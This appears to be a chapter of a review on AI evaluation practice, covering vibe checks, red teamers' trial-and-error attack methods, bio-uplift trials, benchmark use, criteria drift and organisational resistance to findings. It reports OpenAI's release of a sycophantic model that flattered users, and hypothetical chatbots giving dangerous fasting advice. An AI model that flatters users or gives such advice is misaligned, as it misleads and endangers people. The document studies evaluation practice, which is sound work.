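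She was right about that, although much of her method was explicit. She used the same kind of prompt for each character, so a colleague could read and compare the outputs as she had, and her two questions were also explicit. Her sense of how a real person talks and the character's voice both remained tacit. Her marks recorded her reactions as numbers but did not explain them, since she mentioned no rule for what separates a six from a seven. Other people could therefore check which prompt had the best marks but could not have assigned those marks themselves.

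The spreadsheet was still useful. Suppose prompt A scores 8, 7, 8, 7 and 8 for five characters, and prompt B scores 9, 9, 4, 9 and 9. B wins by 40 to 38. The designer might remember only that B was livelier, but the spreadsheet lets her see that B ruined one character and ask whether that matters more than a good average. She can also see that B's average lead is only 0.4. If she marked A in the morning and B in the afternoon, and had become half a point more generous by then, that alone would explain the lead. Evaluation researchers use the term "criteria drift" for such a change in an assessor's standard.

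A construct is the quality that testers want to measure, and a criterion is the level of performance that counts as good enough. The designer's construct was faithfulness to a character. She needed no criterion because she only had to pick the best prompt, but a decision about whether a system is safe to release usually requires one. If every version of the gym's chatbot sometimes encourages members to fast, the company cannot determine whether any version is safe enough from knowing which one scored highest.

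### From likes and dislikes to a list

Another participant worked for a small company on an educational platform that generated stories. Whenever he liked or disliked an output, he tried to work out which feature had caused his reaction. Over time he built a long list of quality markers, which he gave to a language model as evaluation criteria. He found the model most useful when it pointed to specific strengths and weaknesses instead of giving a score. He still made the final decision himself.

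His initial reaction was tacit, and naming a marker made part of it explicit. He might, for example, find a maths story dull, read it again and write down that the sums interrupt the plot. A colleague can then look for the same fault in other stories, or argue that it is not a fault. But the marker is based on his explanation of the reaction, which may be wrong. If the story was dull because it was too long, the team will spend time moving the sums without fixing the problem. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment made this kind of mistake when they denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice, although it had.

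The list fixed the wording of the markers, but the model had to interpret them. The participant did not put into words how he weighed one marker against another or why he overruled the model. He might prefer a story with two listed faults to one with none and be unable to say why.

He could test how much of his judgment the list captured by sorting 100 new stories into those he liked and those he did not, then having a colleague who had not seen his choices sort them using only the list. If they agreed on 95 stories, the list would capture nearly everything he was going by. If he liked about half the stories and they agreed on only 55, the colleague would have done little better than chance. None of the participants whom van der Maden and colleagues quote describes such a check.

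Other teams tried to replace broad words with narrower ones. One participant defined "useful" as saving money or improving quality, and another defined "appropriate" as having a tone and persona that suit the context. Eleven of the 19 had tried to make their ad hoc methods reusable, but most said they had not got as far as they wanted.

Teams can also start from hazards instead of reactions. The data scientist who showed colleagues an imperfect prototype also used system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. His team listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and turned these into requirements for the product. It then linked every test to a requirement, so that when a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had not met. This method makes the reasons for a test explicit before anyone sees an output. But the team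 still has to think of the hazards, and a vibe check may reveal one it missed.

### How red teamers choose what to try next

Red teamers have to choose the next attack as well as judge the reply, and they rely on intuition for that choice too. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) developed a grounded theory of this work from 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave, then asked them to suggest others. Participants included students, an artist, and employees of Microsoft and Google. Few companies had formal red teams for language models at the time, and most participants did this work out of personal interest.

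After the first interview, the researchers prioritized asking participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack while explaining it. This let the interviewer ask about choices as participants made them.

Participants rarely followed a detailed plan. One described starting with a question about whether a model would do something, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Another said that much of the skill was making snap judgments about which techniques would work. Inie and colleagues explain this using reflection-in-action, an idea from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. A tester sends a message partly to see what happens and partly to test a hunch, then uses the reply to revise the hunch and choose the next message. A flat refusal and a partial answer suggest different next steps, and an experienced tester may choose one before being able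 to explain why.

Several participants compared the work to magic or alchemy. One rejected the idea that testers have a toolbox, because people usually know what a tool does and testers cannot be sure what a message will do. He also valued the comparison with magic because it reminded him not to believe his own hype about the models. Inie and colleagues made an "alchemist mindset" part of their definition of red teaming.

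Attacks often stopped working when developers updated their models, and specific techniques became obsolete sooner than the general strategies behind them. A list of successful attacks therefore loses value faster than a tester's ability to devise new ones, which is a good reason to keep skilled people involved even when a company has a large collection of old prompts.

The same study also shows that intuitive testing lacks a clear stopping rule. Testers stopped when an output was good enough, and most non-professionals estimated that an attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. That is enough to show that a failure exists, but if a tester finds nothing in an afternoon, we learn only that the model withstood one person's attempts for that long.

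Most participants had no structured way to keep track of their prompts or the replies, although many thought they should have one. Without a record of failed attempts, a tester cannot work out how often those snap judgments were right, and successes are easier to remember. One more systematic participant described a grid with approaches along one side and sensitive attributes such as age and gender along the other, which would show where a model failed more often. The grid showed which combinations he had covered, but he still relied on his own judgment to recognise a biased reply.

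### How common the practice is

Informal inspection was common before ChatGPT. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generation software and surveyed 61, about half of them academics. In the survey, 77% said that they always or often examined outputs by hand, but only 38% of those people always or often used a formal method to do so. One interviewee read many samples and chose whichever system seemed better overall.

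The survey also found that 71% of practitioners considered their own inspection reliable and 50% considered automatic metrics reliable. Respondents rated each method separately, so these figures do not mean that 71% trusted inspection more than metrics. Most people used both, and 85% always or often used automatic metrics. Measuring how people use a system after its release had the most support, at 89%, but only 30% of respondents conducted evaluations with users of a released system.

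For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were adding language models to products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 staff. They received 332 responses, of which 182 dealt with language models. In that part of the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spent on manual testing, but it is a share of respondents. The response rate was below 3%, so the figure may not represent Microsoft's developers as a whole.

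The Microsoft survey also suggests that automation does not necessarily make criteria explicit. About half of respondents (50.6%) had tried using a language model to judge subjective qualities such as fluency, but only 33.8% had tried establishing clear rubrics and scoring methods. Some teams had probably used a model to judge outputs without first agreeing on the criteria. Such a team can generate thousands of scores, but the standard behind them may be no clearer than a designer's gut feeling. Interviewees also complained that these automated judges were inconsistent.

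In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide newer figures for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had a system in use or in a pilot. Human evaluation was the main method for 74% of these deployed systems, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. But human evaluation is much broader than vibe checks and can include careful review by specialists.

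*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing" by name, defining it loosely as judging a model through direct interaction with one's own prompts or tasks. Of the respondents, 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers recruited through social media, and 92% of respondents used AI tools every day. The survey shows that vibe-testing is familiar to enthusiasts, but it is weak evidence of how professional safety testers make decisions.

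These surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they cannot show whether reliance on intuition is rising or falling.

### An attempt to formalise the vibe check

Itzhak and colleagues then tried to turn the practice into a method that software could repeat. They collected 40 public comparisons of models from sources like blogs, forums and video reviews. With the help of two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, they picked out each case in which a reviewer tried a specific task and judged the result. They concluded that people personalise both what they ask a model and how they judge its response. They listed seven ways the inputs varied, including the type of task and how much the request left unsaid, and eleven aspects of the judgment, including correctness, clarity, fit with the person's work, and trustworthiness or safety.

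They built a program that imitates this process for short coding problems. It starts with a description of an imaginary user, such as a beginner learning Python, and turns it into a profile of what that user would ask and value. A language model rewrites standard benchmark problems to suit the profile. Two models answer each rewritten problem, and if only one answer is correct, that answer wins. Otherwise a panel of language models judges which answer this user would prefer. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

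The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o on one benchmark:

| Imaginary user | Original problems | Personalised problems | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 94% | 8% |
| Intermediate | 16% | 77% | 19% |
| Researcher | 63% | 97% | 70% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 82% | 95% |

For the first two users, personalising the problems reversed the result, while neutral rewording made little difference. The effect was much smaller for two Qwen models, where the larger model won 54% of comparisons for the beginner with either set of problems. Still, the experiment supports the common complaint that a benchmark with one fixed wording can rank models differently from a test that reflects a particular user's needs.

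The evidence that people would make the same choices is weaker. Six graduate students judged a sample of the comparisons and agreed with the automated judges 89% of the time on the original problems. Only eight comparisons in the sample used personalised problems. Agreement on those was low, and the researchers call that part of the check inconclusive. But the reversals depend on the personalised problems, and the automated judges may have favoured one style of answer. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three judges in its own match against GPT-4o.

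The program also leaves out much of what matters for a safety judgment. The researchers dropped safety and stability from the experiments because they were less relevant to single coding questions, and they did not test longer conversations. The program works from a written description of the user, so it cannot use what a tester knows but is unable to put into words. Although the experiment shows that software can apply stated preferences, it does not show that software can replace a tester who senses that something is wrong.

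### A necessary adaptation or a passing stage

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support them instead of replacing them. They give four reasons. Developers design models for general use, so standard benchmarks reveal little about a particular product. The same request can produce different answers, and people may legitimately disagree about which is correct. Teams often cannot work out what to fix from familiar metrics. Busy teams may also not think new evaluation tools are worth the time they take to learn.

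Only some of these reasons support relying on intuition permanently. Tools may become easier to use, and a team can write a benchmark for its own product. Disagreement about what counts as a good answer is harder to remove, because neither measurement nor one designer's intuition can settle whose standard to apply.

If anything, the models' unpredictability is a reason to measure more. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations about dieting. Someone who tries 20 such conversations has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no failure. With 300 conversations, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A person is unlikely to read 300 conversations at every update, so the team needs software to check most of them. The software needs a description of dangerous advice, which the team may be able to write only after someone has noticed an example.

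Others trust measurement more. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thinks thorough, repeatable tests are the most important difference between reliable AI systems and those whose developers just hope they work. Nahar and colleagues describe manual testing as laborious and inefficient, and several of the solutions they found at Microsoft aim to reduce it. On this view, teams rely on intuition because the tests are not yet good enough.

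Van der Maden and colleagues also place Zhou and colleagues on this side, quoting one of Zhou's interviewees, who said everyone was in an "in-between phase". The interviewee was talking about people using any automatic metric they could find. Zhou and colleagues did worry that practitioners who inspect outputs may not resemble the people who use those outputs, but they wanted practitioners to explain how they inspect rather than stop.

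Van der Maden and colleagues partly agree with the advocates of measurement. They want to make vibe checks more systematic, as did many of their participants. The two sides disagree about how much judgment will remain once teams have made explicit everything they can. The researchers come partly from design and human-computer interaction, which value interpretive methods, and they acknowledge that this background influenced their reading of the interviews.

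An incident at OpenAI offers some support to both views. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an April 2025 update that made its model excessively eager to please. Experienced staff tested the update before launch in what the company calls vibe checks, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and began withdrawing it a few days later. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the vibe checks.

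The testers were more concerned about tone and style, though, and none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The user trial was also a poor way to find it, because people often enjoy agreement and their approval may rise as the problem gets worse. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would also block launches on the basis of impressions it could not fully measure.

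One incident cannot show how much weight such impressions deserve, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose a company releases 20 updates and two go badly. If testers had doubts about those two and one other, two of their three warnings were correct, and the company should probably listen to them. If they had doubts about those two and nine others, only two of their eleven warnings were correct. The company's account of a warning it ignored could be equally persuasive in either case.

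None of the interview studies measured whether practitioners' intuitions were right. Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what participants said they did and acknowledge that observation might reveal something different. Inie and colleagues asked for demonstrations but did not compare testers' predictions with the results. The continued use of vibe checks also does not show that they are necessary, since people may use them only because they are quick and need few resources.

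A company could test the two views by asking its testers to record their impressions of each update before seeing any scores, including what bothered them and how confident they were. Months later, people who had seen neither the impressions nor the scores would classify what had gone wrong after release. Analysts could then check whether adding the impressions to the scores better predicted those problems. After each round, the team would turn every impression it could explain into a new test. If impressions still improved the predictions after many rounds, that would support the view that they are a necessary adaptation. If the improvement shrank towards zero, they would look more like a stage on the way to better measurement.

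The company would never see how the updates it blocked performed in use, and it might have to release some of the less worrying ones to a small group of users to find out. Serious failures are also rare, so a single company might need years of releases, or records from other companies, to have enough to compare.

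## Reading unclear or conflicting results

A formal experiment can be as hard to interpret as an informal impression. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI system. Developers and governments use such studies to judge, for example, whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Most are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the AI system, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

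For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. All 16 had run or were running uplift studies, in fields that included biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. RAND, a US research organisation, published this research as a working paper in March 2026 under the title *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, which the researchers attribute to limits on what company staff may disclose. The 16 studies that interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Three of the studies will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

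### What goes wrong in an uplift study

Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. A study has construct validity if its tasks, tools and measures match what the researchers want to know about. It has internal validity if the AI system caused the difference between the groups, and external validity if the result holds for other people, places and times.

A model can change during a study. While designing an experiment, one interviewee noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If only some participants get the new version, members of the same group receive different treatments, which weakens internal validity. If everyone gets it at once, the comparison may still be fair, but it is now about a changing product rather than a particular model. Researchers depend on developers to prevent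 this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends and labeling every change. Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems and consider only this one new to language models, since trials in other fields offer at least some precedent for the rest.

The baseline can shift too. Programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. As AI spreads into search engines and office software, it becomes harder to define which tools a group "without AI" should have, which threatens construct validity. Changes over time threaten external validity. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the baseline hide a large change overall. If novices succeed at a task 20% of the time unaided, and each of four successive models adds 10 points to the success rate with the previous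 one, studies comparing each model with its predecessor would find only modest uplifts, although the success rate had tripled to 60%. Interviewees wanted researchers to agree on standard comparison groups and to state which older tools the AI system replaces.

Differences in user skill affect both internal and external validity. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. If one group contains more skilled users, researchers can mistake their skill for an effect of the model. If both groups consist of beginners, the result is weak evidence about experienced users. Researchers can measure skill when they recruit, balance it between the groups, train everyone first or adjust for it in the analysis.

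Members of the comparison group may also secretly use a chatbot or pick up tips from classmates who have one. An interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where people who do not receive the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere. Researchers have handed out restricted laptops, kept the groups apart and offered amnesty to anyone who later admits cheating. These precautions protect internal validity but can make the setting less realistic. Paying participants for success imitates an attacker's motivation but also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

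Even a perfectly run trial supports only narrow conclusions. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. A study of one route to a weapon does not rule out other routes. Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect their performance. One interviewee pointed out that people often confuse how well users can exploit a model today with how well they might exploit it after a few years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know what users could do after that practice, which the trial does not measure.

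### One result, two conclusions

Suppose, in an invented study, that a developer gives 20 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Ten may use the web and a new model, and ten may use only the web. Six people succeed with AI and three without. The difference is 30 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval for it is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.3 × 0.7/10) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.42

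or −12 to +72 points. The result therefore fits a model that slightly hinders people, and also one that helps them enormously.

An engineer on the project concludes that there is no evidence of uplift because the interval includes zero. If nine of these 20 people would have succeeded with or without AI, a random split would put six or more of them in the AI group about 18% of the time. A biosecurity adviser treats the same result as a warning, because six people succeeded with the model and three without it, and the interval includes uplifts of 50 percentage points or more.

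The engineer and the adviser agree about the data and the arithmetic, but the engineer assumes the model is harmless until the evidence shows otherwise, while the adviser assumes it is dangerous until the evidence rules that out. Both have followed the written procedure if it says only that the company will "assess uplift".

In a study this small, that assumption practically decides the outcome. If the model really doubled novices' success rate from 30% to 60%, only about a third of such studies would produce an interval entirely above zero, so the engineer's rule would usually clear the model. The adviser's rule would usually reject a harmless model. Suppose she accepts the model only if the top of the interval is below 20 points. If three people in ten succeeded in each group, the top would be at 40 points. At those success rates, the company would need 41 people in each group to bring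 the top just under 20.

The company could settle much of this before the study by writing down how large an uplift would matter and who has to prove what, then recruiting enough people to detect it. It would still have to interpret problems that arise during the study. Suppose that two of the three people who succeeded without AI later admit to using a chatbot on their phones. Excluding them leaves one success in eight in the comparison group, and the difference grows to about 48 points, with an approximate interval from +9 to +86. That seems to answer the engineer's objection, but under Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance is about 7%, just above the customary limit of 5%. Excluding the two also undermines the random comparison, because they may have been the most determined people in their group.

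Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran an even smaller pilot study, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work to insert a gene into bacteria and make the bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five could use the web and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the web.

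| Outcome | With o1 (of 5) | Web only (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

The gap is 40 points on the first measure and 20 on the other two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the later successes harder to attribute. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to test for uplift. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, but the results are just as consistent with no uplift.

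Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should describe how AI changes people's work rather than aim for statistical significance. The groups in their study differed most on the second day, when participants had to grow bacteria to the right density and trigger production of a protein. In earlier trials, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this but slowed people down with long replies. Such observations can show developers where a safeguard might work, such as having the model refuse detailed help with laboratory equipment. The researchers defend this approach partly by saying that nobody currently needs a go or no-go answer from an uplift study, but a company does need one if it uses such a study to decide on a release.

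### Scores that can stop a model but not clear it

Most teams have no uplift study and rely more on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products or investment, and three in policy. All 19 used benchmarks to compare models. Academics often considered a higher score enough to call a new method better, but people in product and policy wanted more evidence before making an important decision.

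Hardy and colleagues found that a poor result could disqualify a model from release, but a good one was not enough to qualify it. One research engineer called the effect of a poor result a "hammer blow". A scientist who builds safety benchmarks said he became nervous whenever colleagues called a model launchable because of a benchmark. Practice evidently varies, though, since a software developer in the same study had never seen anyone launch a product or hold one back because of a score.

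The reluctance to rely on high scores makes sense, because a comparison does not show whether the better model is good enough. One participant described legal benchmarks on which models score between 70% and 80%. Readers cannot tell whether to rely on such a model or wait for one that scores 95%, and the answer may change if they learn that people score 60%. Suppose an update cuts the share of dieting conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice from 4% to 2%. This is a clear improvement, but with 100,000 dieting conversations a month, 2,000 would still include dangerous advice. The company has to decide whether that is acceptable, because the benchmark does not define an acceptable rate.

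Turning a comparison of models into a decision is harder when safety is involved. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that comparing two models' risks is feasible, but assessing one model's absolute risk is much harder because people will use the model differently from how it was tested. A doctoral student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. The scientist who builds safety benchmarks could not use public ones because his company defines safety through its own policy.

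Treating low scores as a veto has a less obvious drawback if people check bad results more carefully than good ones. The same scientist recalled late nights when his team responded to a disappointing score by looking for mistakes and trying to get another checkpoint, a saved version of the model, ready before release. They sometimes found a real error. But suppose a version has a 50% chance of passing a noisy test, and the team tries another, equally good version whenever one fails. A single retry raises the chance of a pass to 75%, although the models are no better. A team can guard against this by also confirming good results on new test material.

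Few of Hardy and colleagues' participants had rejected benchmarks altogether, so the study provides more evidence about how people supplement benchmark scores than about how they work without them.

### Knowing that something failed but not what to change

A team may stop a release because of a low score but not know how to fix the product. Van der Maden and colleagues, who interviewed product teams, call this the results-actionability gap, in which teams collect evaluation data but cannot use it to make improvements. The problem affected 17 of their 19 participants.

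Some results are too vague to show what needs changing. A researcher who was developing a training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. His team had not noticed this but accepted that she was right. They still did not know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Other results are precise but have too many possible causes. A designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was little help if he did not know what had produced it.

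Results are hard to interpret because teams build these products from several parts. A typical product has a retrieval system, which searches a company's documents for relevant passages, and a prompt with instructions for how a language model should use them, each with its own settings. A wrong answer may mean that the search found the wrong passage, the prompt was unclear, or the model ignored both.

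Suppose the gym chain's chatbot uses the company's health guidance to answer questions, and 50 of 100 test answers contradict that guidance. The team could first rerun those 50 questions unchanged. Suppose the chatbot now gets five right by luck. The team could then give the model the correct passage for each question by hand. If it gets 35 of the 50 right, poor retrieval probably explains about 30 of the failures. For the rest, the team would try a clearer prompt and then a different model. After each change, it would rerun the 50 questions that the chatbot originally got right, to check that the change hadn't broken anything.

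Faults are harder to trace when components interact. One data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that a fault might lie in a combination of six components, and that finding it could require a whole new set of tests. If each component had three settings, there would be 3^6 = 729 combinations. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time. In this example, that means trying the two other settings of each component, or 12 alternatives to the current design, but it can miss a fault that disappears only when two settings change together. They also advise teams to list each component's most likely failure during design, along with how to detect it and what to adjust, and to record what every change did. They based this advice on related research and accounts from teams that seemed to be coping, but did not test whether it works.

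Better diagnosis would not solve every case they describe. One participant's team measured groundedness, the extent to which a chatbot's answers rest on the retrieved documents. She asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied. Even if the engineers had known which component was at fault, the team had never decided which score would require action. The engineer and the biosecurity adviser in the invented uplift study also lacked a criterion for when a result would require action.

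### How colleagues come to trust a number

Data scientists faced these difficulties before chatbots. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes a large US e-commerce and media company where Passi worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 while studying his colleagues. The researchers conducted more than 50 interviews and could compare them with the meetings Passi attended. The projects concerned business predictions rather than safety, but they show how people make a disappointing number acceptable.

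One team was trying to predict which customers would cancel a service. The team defined accuracy as the share of customers flagged by the model who actually left. One model reached about 20% and another about 30%, and the director of data science was disappointed in both. A business analyst had expected 80% or 90%.

The team came to view the scores more favourably even though the scores had not improved. The data scientists argued that customers leave for reasons no dataset records, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They also stopped labelling customers as likely or unlikely to leave and instead ranked them by risk. The director said the ranking would draw attention away from the 30%.

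The reinterpretation was self-serving but not necessarily wrong. The technology chief of the business that would use the predictions said he would be delighted with a list of 2,700 customers if it contained all 500 who were about to leave. Only 18.5% of the names on that list would be correct, a lower share than either model achieved, but he cared more about how many departing customers the list would miss, which the accuracy score did not measure. The same score can be a failure or a success depending on the decision it is used for, so it matters whether people choose the measure before or after they see the result.

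Intuition served as another check, though a weak one. When the data scientists presented the factors their models weighted most heavily, the business analysts called the results useful within minutes, without looking at individual customers, because the factors matched what they already believed. One analyst asked why a factor the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted which customers would leave. That is possible, but if people count agreement with intuition as support for a model and disagreement as a discovery, no list of factors can be evidence against the model. The analysts did agree to a pilot, which could provide such evidence.

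Passi and Jackson several times saw colleagues break unsatisfactory numbers into their components, but these colleagues often took satisfactory numbers at face value. In Hardy et al.'s study, people also investigated when they saw a bad score. In both settings, errors that make a system look good are therefore more likely to go undetected.

In another project, a team wanted to predict whether loan applicants had a credit score above 500, the point at which lenders became likely to approve them. Many records gave only a range, such as 476 to 525, so the score could be on either side of 500. The data scientist tried several ways of handling these records, but each made the model less accurate. He then deleted them all, and the model reached 76% accuracy. He acknowledged that this was imperfect, but the figure now excluded the applicants closest to the threshold, who were the hardest to classify.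 A safety team would make the same mistake if it left half-refusals out of a test because graders could not agree on them. The business staff disliked the 76% figure, and because nobody could explain how the model reached particular decisions, they would not agree even to a pilot.

More recent interviews suggest that practitioners still choose which numbers to report partly for their effect on colleagues. A data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that her team reported a single F1 score instead of precision and recall separately, because people could grasp one number even if they did not know what it meant. The safety scientist in Hardy and colleagues' study rarely reported just one number, because an improvement on one measure often came with a loss on another. This annoyed developers who wanted a single target. A single number is easier to act on, but it hides the trade-off that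 a safety reviewer may need to see.

### Criteria that change during grading

A measure chosen in advance can still change in meaning if the people applying it change their minds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this. The researchers had built a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, has a person mark some outputs good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it on a task in which a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

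Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also showed them what their criteria should be. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, first rejected any output that included words other than proper nouns. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. One of them also admitted to marking an output as bad only for consistency with earlier grades, although he did not think it was bad.

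Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs contain one stray word and another five are plainly wrong. Under the strict rule, 75 outputs pass. Under the relaxed rule, which allows the stray word, 95 pass. If someone grades an old model under the strict rule and a new model under the relaxed one, the new model will appear 20 points better even if the two behave identically.

Some drift happens because graders learn something, as when they discover a fault that nobody had listed. In the proper-noun case, however, Shankar and colleagues observed people adjusting the standard to fit what the model did. That might be harmless for tweets, but it is worrying in a safety test. A grader who has read hundreds of refusals that end with a small hint may start to see the hint as normal. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work, then going back to regrade.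 A safety team could similarly keep every version of a criterion and apply the final one to all the outputs. It could also mix the old and new models' replies so that graders do not know which model wrote each one.

It is unclear whether criteria would eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and changing the model or the prompt produces new outputs. They compare this to courts, which refine their standards as new cases come in. But their participants spent only a short session on a task the researchers supplied. People who have graded the same product for months might have more stable criteria.

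Later studies have found that practitioners use criteria that can change, and sometimes plan for those changes. One participant in Hardy and colleagues' study let subject experts revise a grading scheme and immediately see how the grades changed. Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams treated success more as an agreement they renegotiated for each project than as a fixed threshold. Changing the criteria makes them fit the product better, but makes it hard to compare a pass on one project with a pass on another.

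### Which evidence researchers accept

People can also disagree about a result because they doubt the method that produced it. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, asking them to rate methods for studying four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, while others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

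When a risk was serious and current, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, favoured methods involving people by 0.74 points on the rating scale, and technical researchers favoured them by an estimated 0.42. In both groups, this preference was 0.38 points smaller for less serious risks and 0.33 points smaller for future ones. For less serious future risks, the estimates were close to neutral for sociotechnical researchers (+0.03) and slightly in favour of methods without people for technical researchers (−0.29).

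Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers value studies of people less. But they measured the difference between two ratings, so part of the gap could come from technical researchers rating benchmarks and simulations higher. Most of the sample also came from one conference that brings the two communities together, and researchers who avoid such events may differ more.

Some of the explanations in the 17 interviews are objections to the quality of the evidence. A governance researcher called existing trials of people working with AI poorly designed and badly controlled, and an industry researcher noted that developers update models too often to test each version on people. Other explanations have more to do with training and status. A technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. Another feared that colleagues in theoretical AI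 would dismiss studies of people as "woman" research and would take her less seriously if she did any.

Many interviewees described uplift studies as the preferred way to study people, probably because they produce a number, the kind of result technical researchers are used to. The preference is understandable because random assignment can separate the effect of AI from other causes, which interviews cannot do. But a trial with ten people in each group may leave the size of that effect almost unknown, while careful observation of the same 20 people could show how the model helped them and where it failed. One sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale overlook how much they can learn from ten people.

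Cost discourages researchers across disciplines from studying people. One technical researcher lost a grant and abandoned a planned study of people using AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000, whereas another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Yet the survey found no significant difference between disciplines in how much time, money or access to participants held researchers back, so these obstacles do not easily explain why technical researchers differ from sociotechnical ones. Unfamiliarity with the methods is a better explanation, since technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods as an obstacle to studying people at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with about 0.9 among sociotechnical researchers. Technical researchers also collaborated less often with other disciplines, so they had fewer chances to work with someone who knew the methods.

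## How findings are negotiated inside organisations

The specialists who look at a finding may all accept it, but nothing changes unless someone delays a launch, pays for a fix or alters a requirement. That person is usually a product manager or an executive who did not see the test.

Suppose a tester finds that a gym chain's chatbot has helped a member plan a three-day fast. She shows the conversation to the product manager, who had thought the chatbot was safe. If he changes his mind and postpones the launch, new evidence has changed a judgment. If he launches anyway, he has overruled her without changing her view that the chatbot is unsafe. She might also have kept the finding to herself, perhaps because her last warning made her unpopular, or because she considers fasting a diet issue rather than a safety issue.

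One release can involve more than one of these outcomes. Before releasing an overly agreeable model in April 2025, OpenAI overruled testers who felt generally uneasy about it, but nobody had raised sycophancy as a specific concern.

### Testers and the people above them

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked interviewees to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and most of their counts cover only the other 15.

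Of those 15, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two did red teaming under contract and two worked on government projects. They were 20 to 35 years old, 26 on average, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Only one was a product manager. Most of the evidence therefore comes from young testers describing decisions by people who were not interviewed.

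Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the system, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem may mean rebuilding something the company has already paid for. Ren and colleagues call it "organisational resistance" when red teamers find a serious weakness and the organisation refuses to make the necessary changes.

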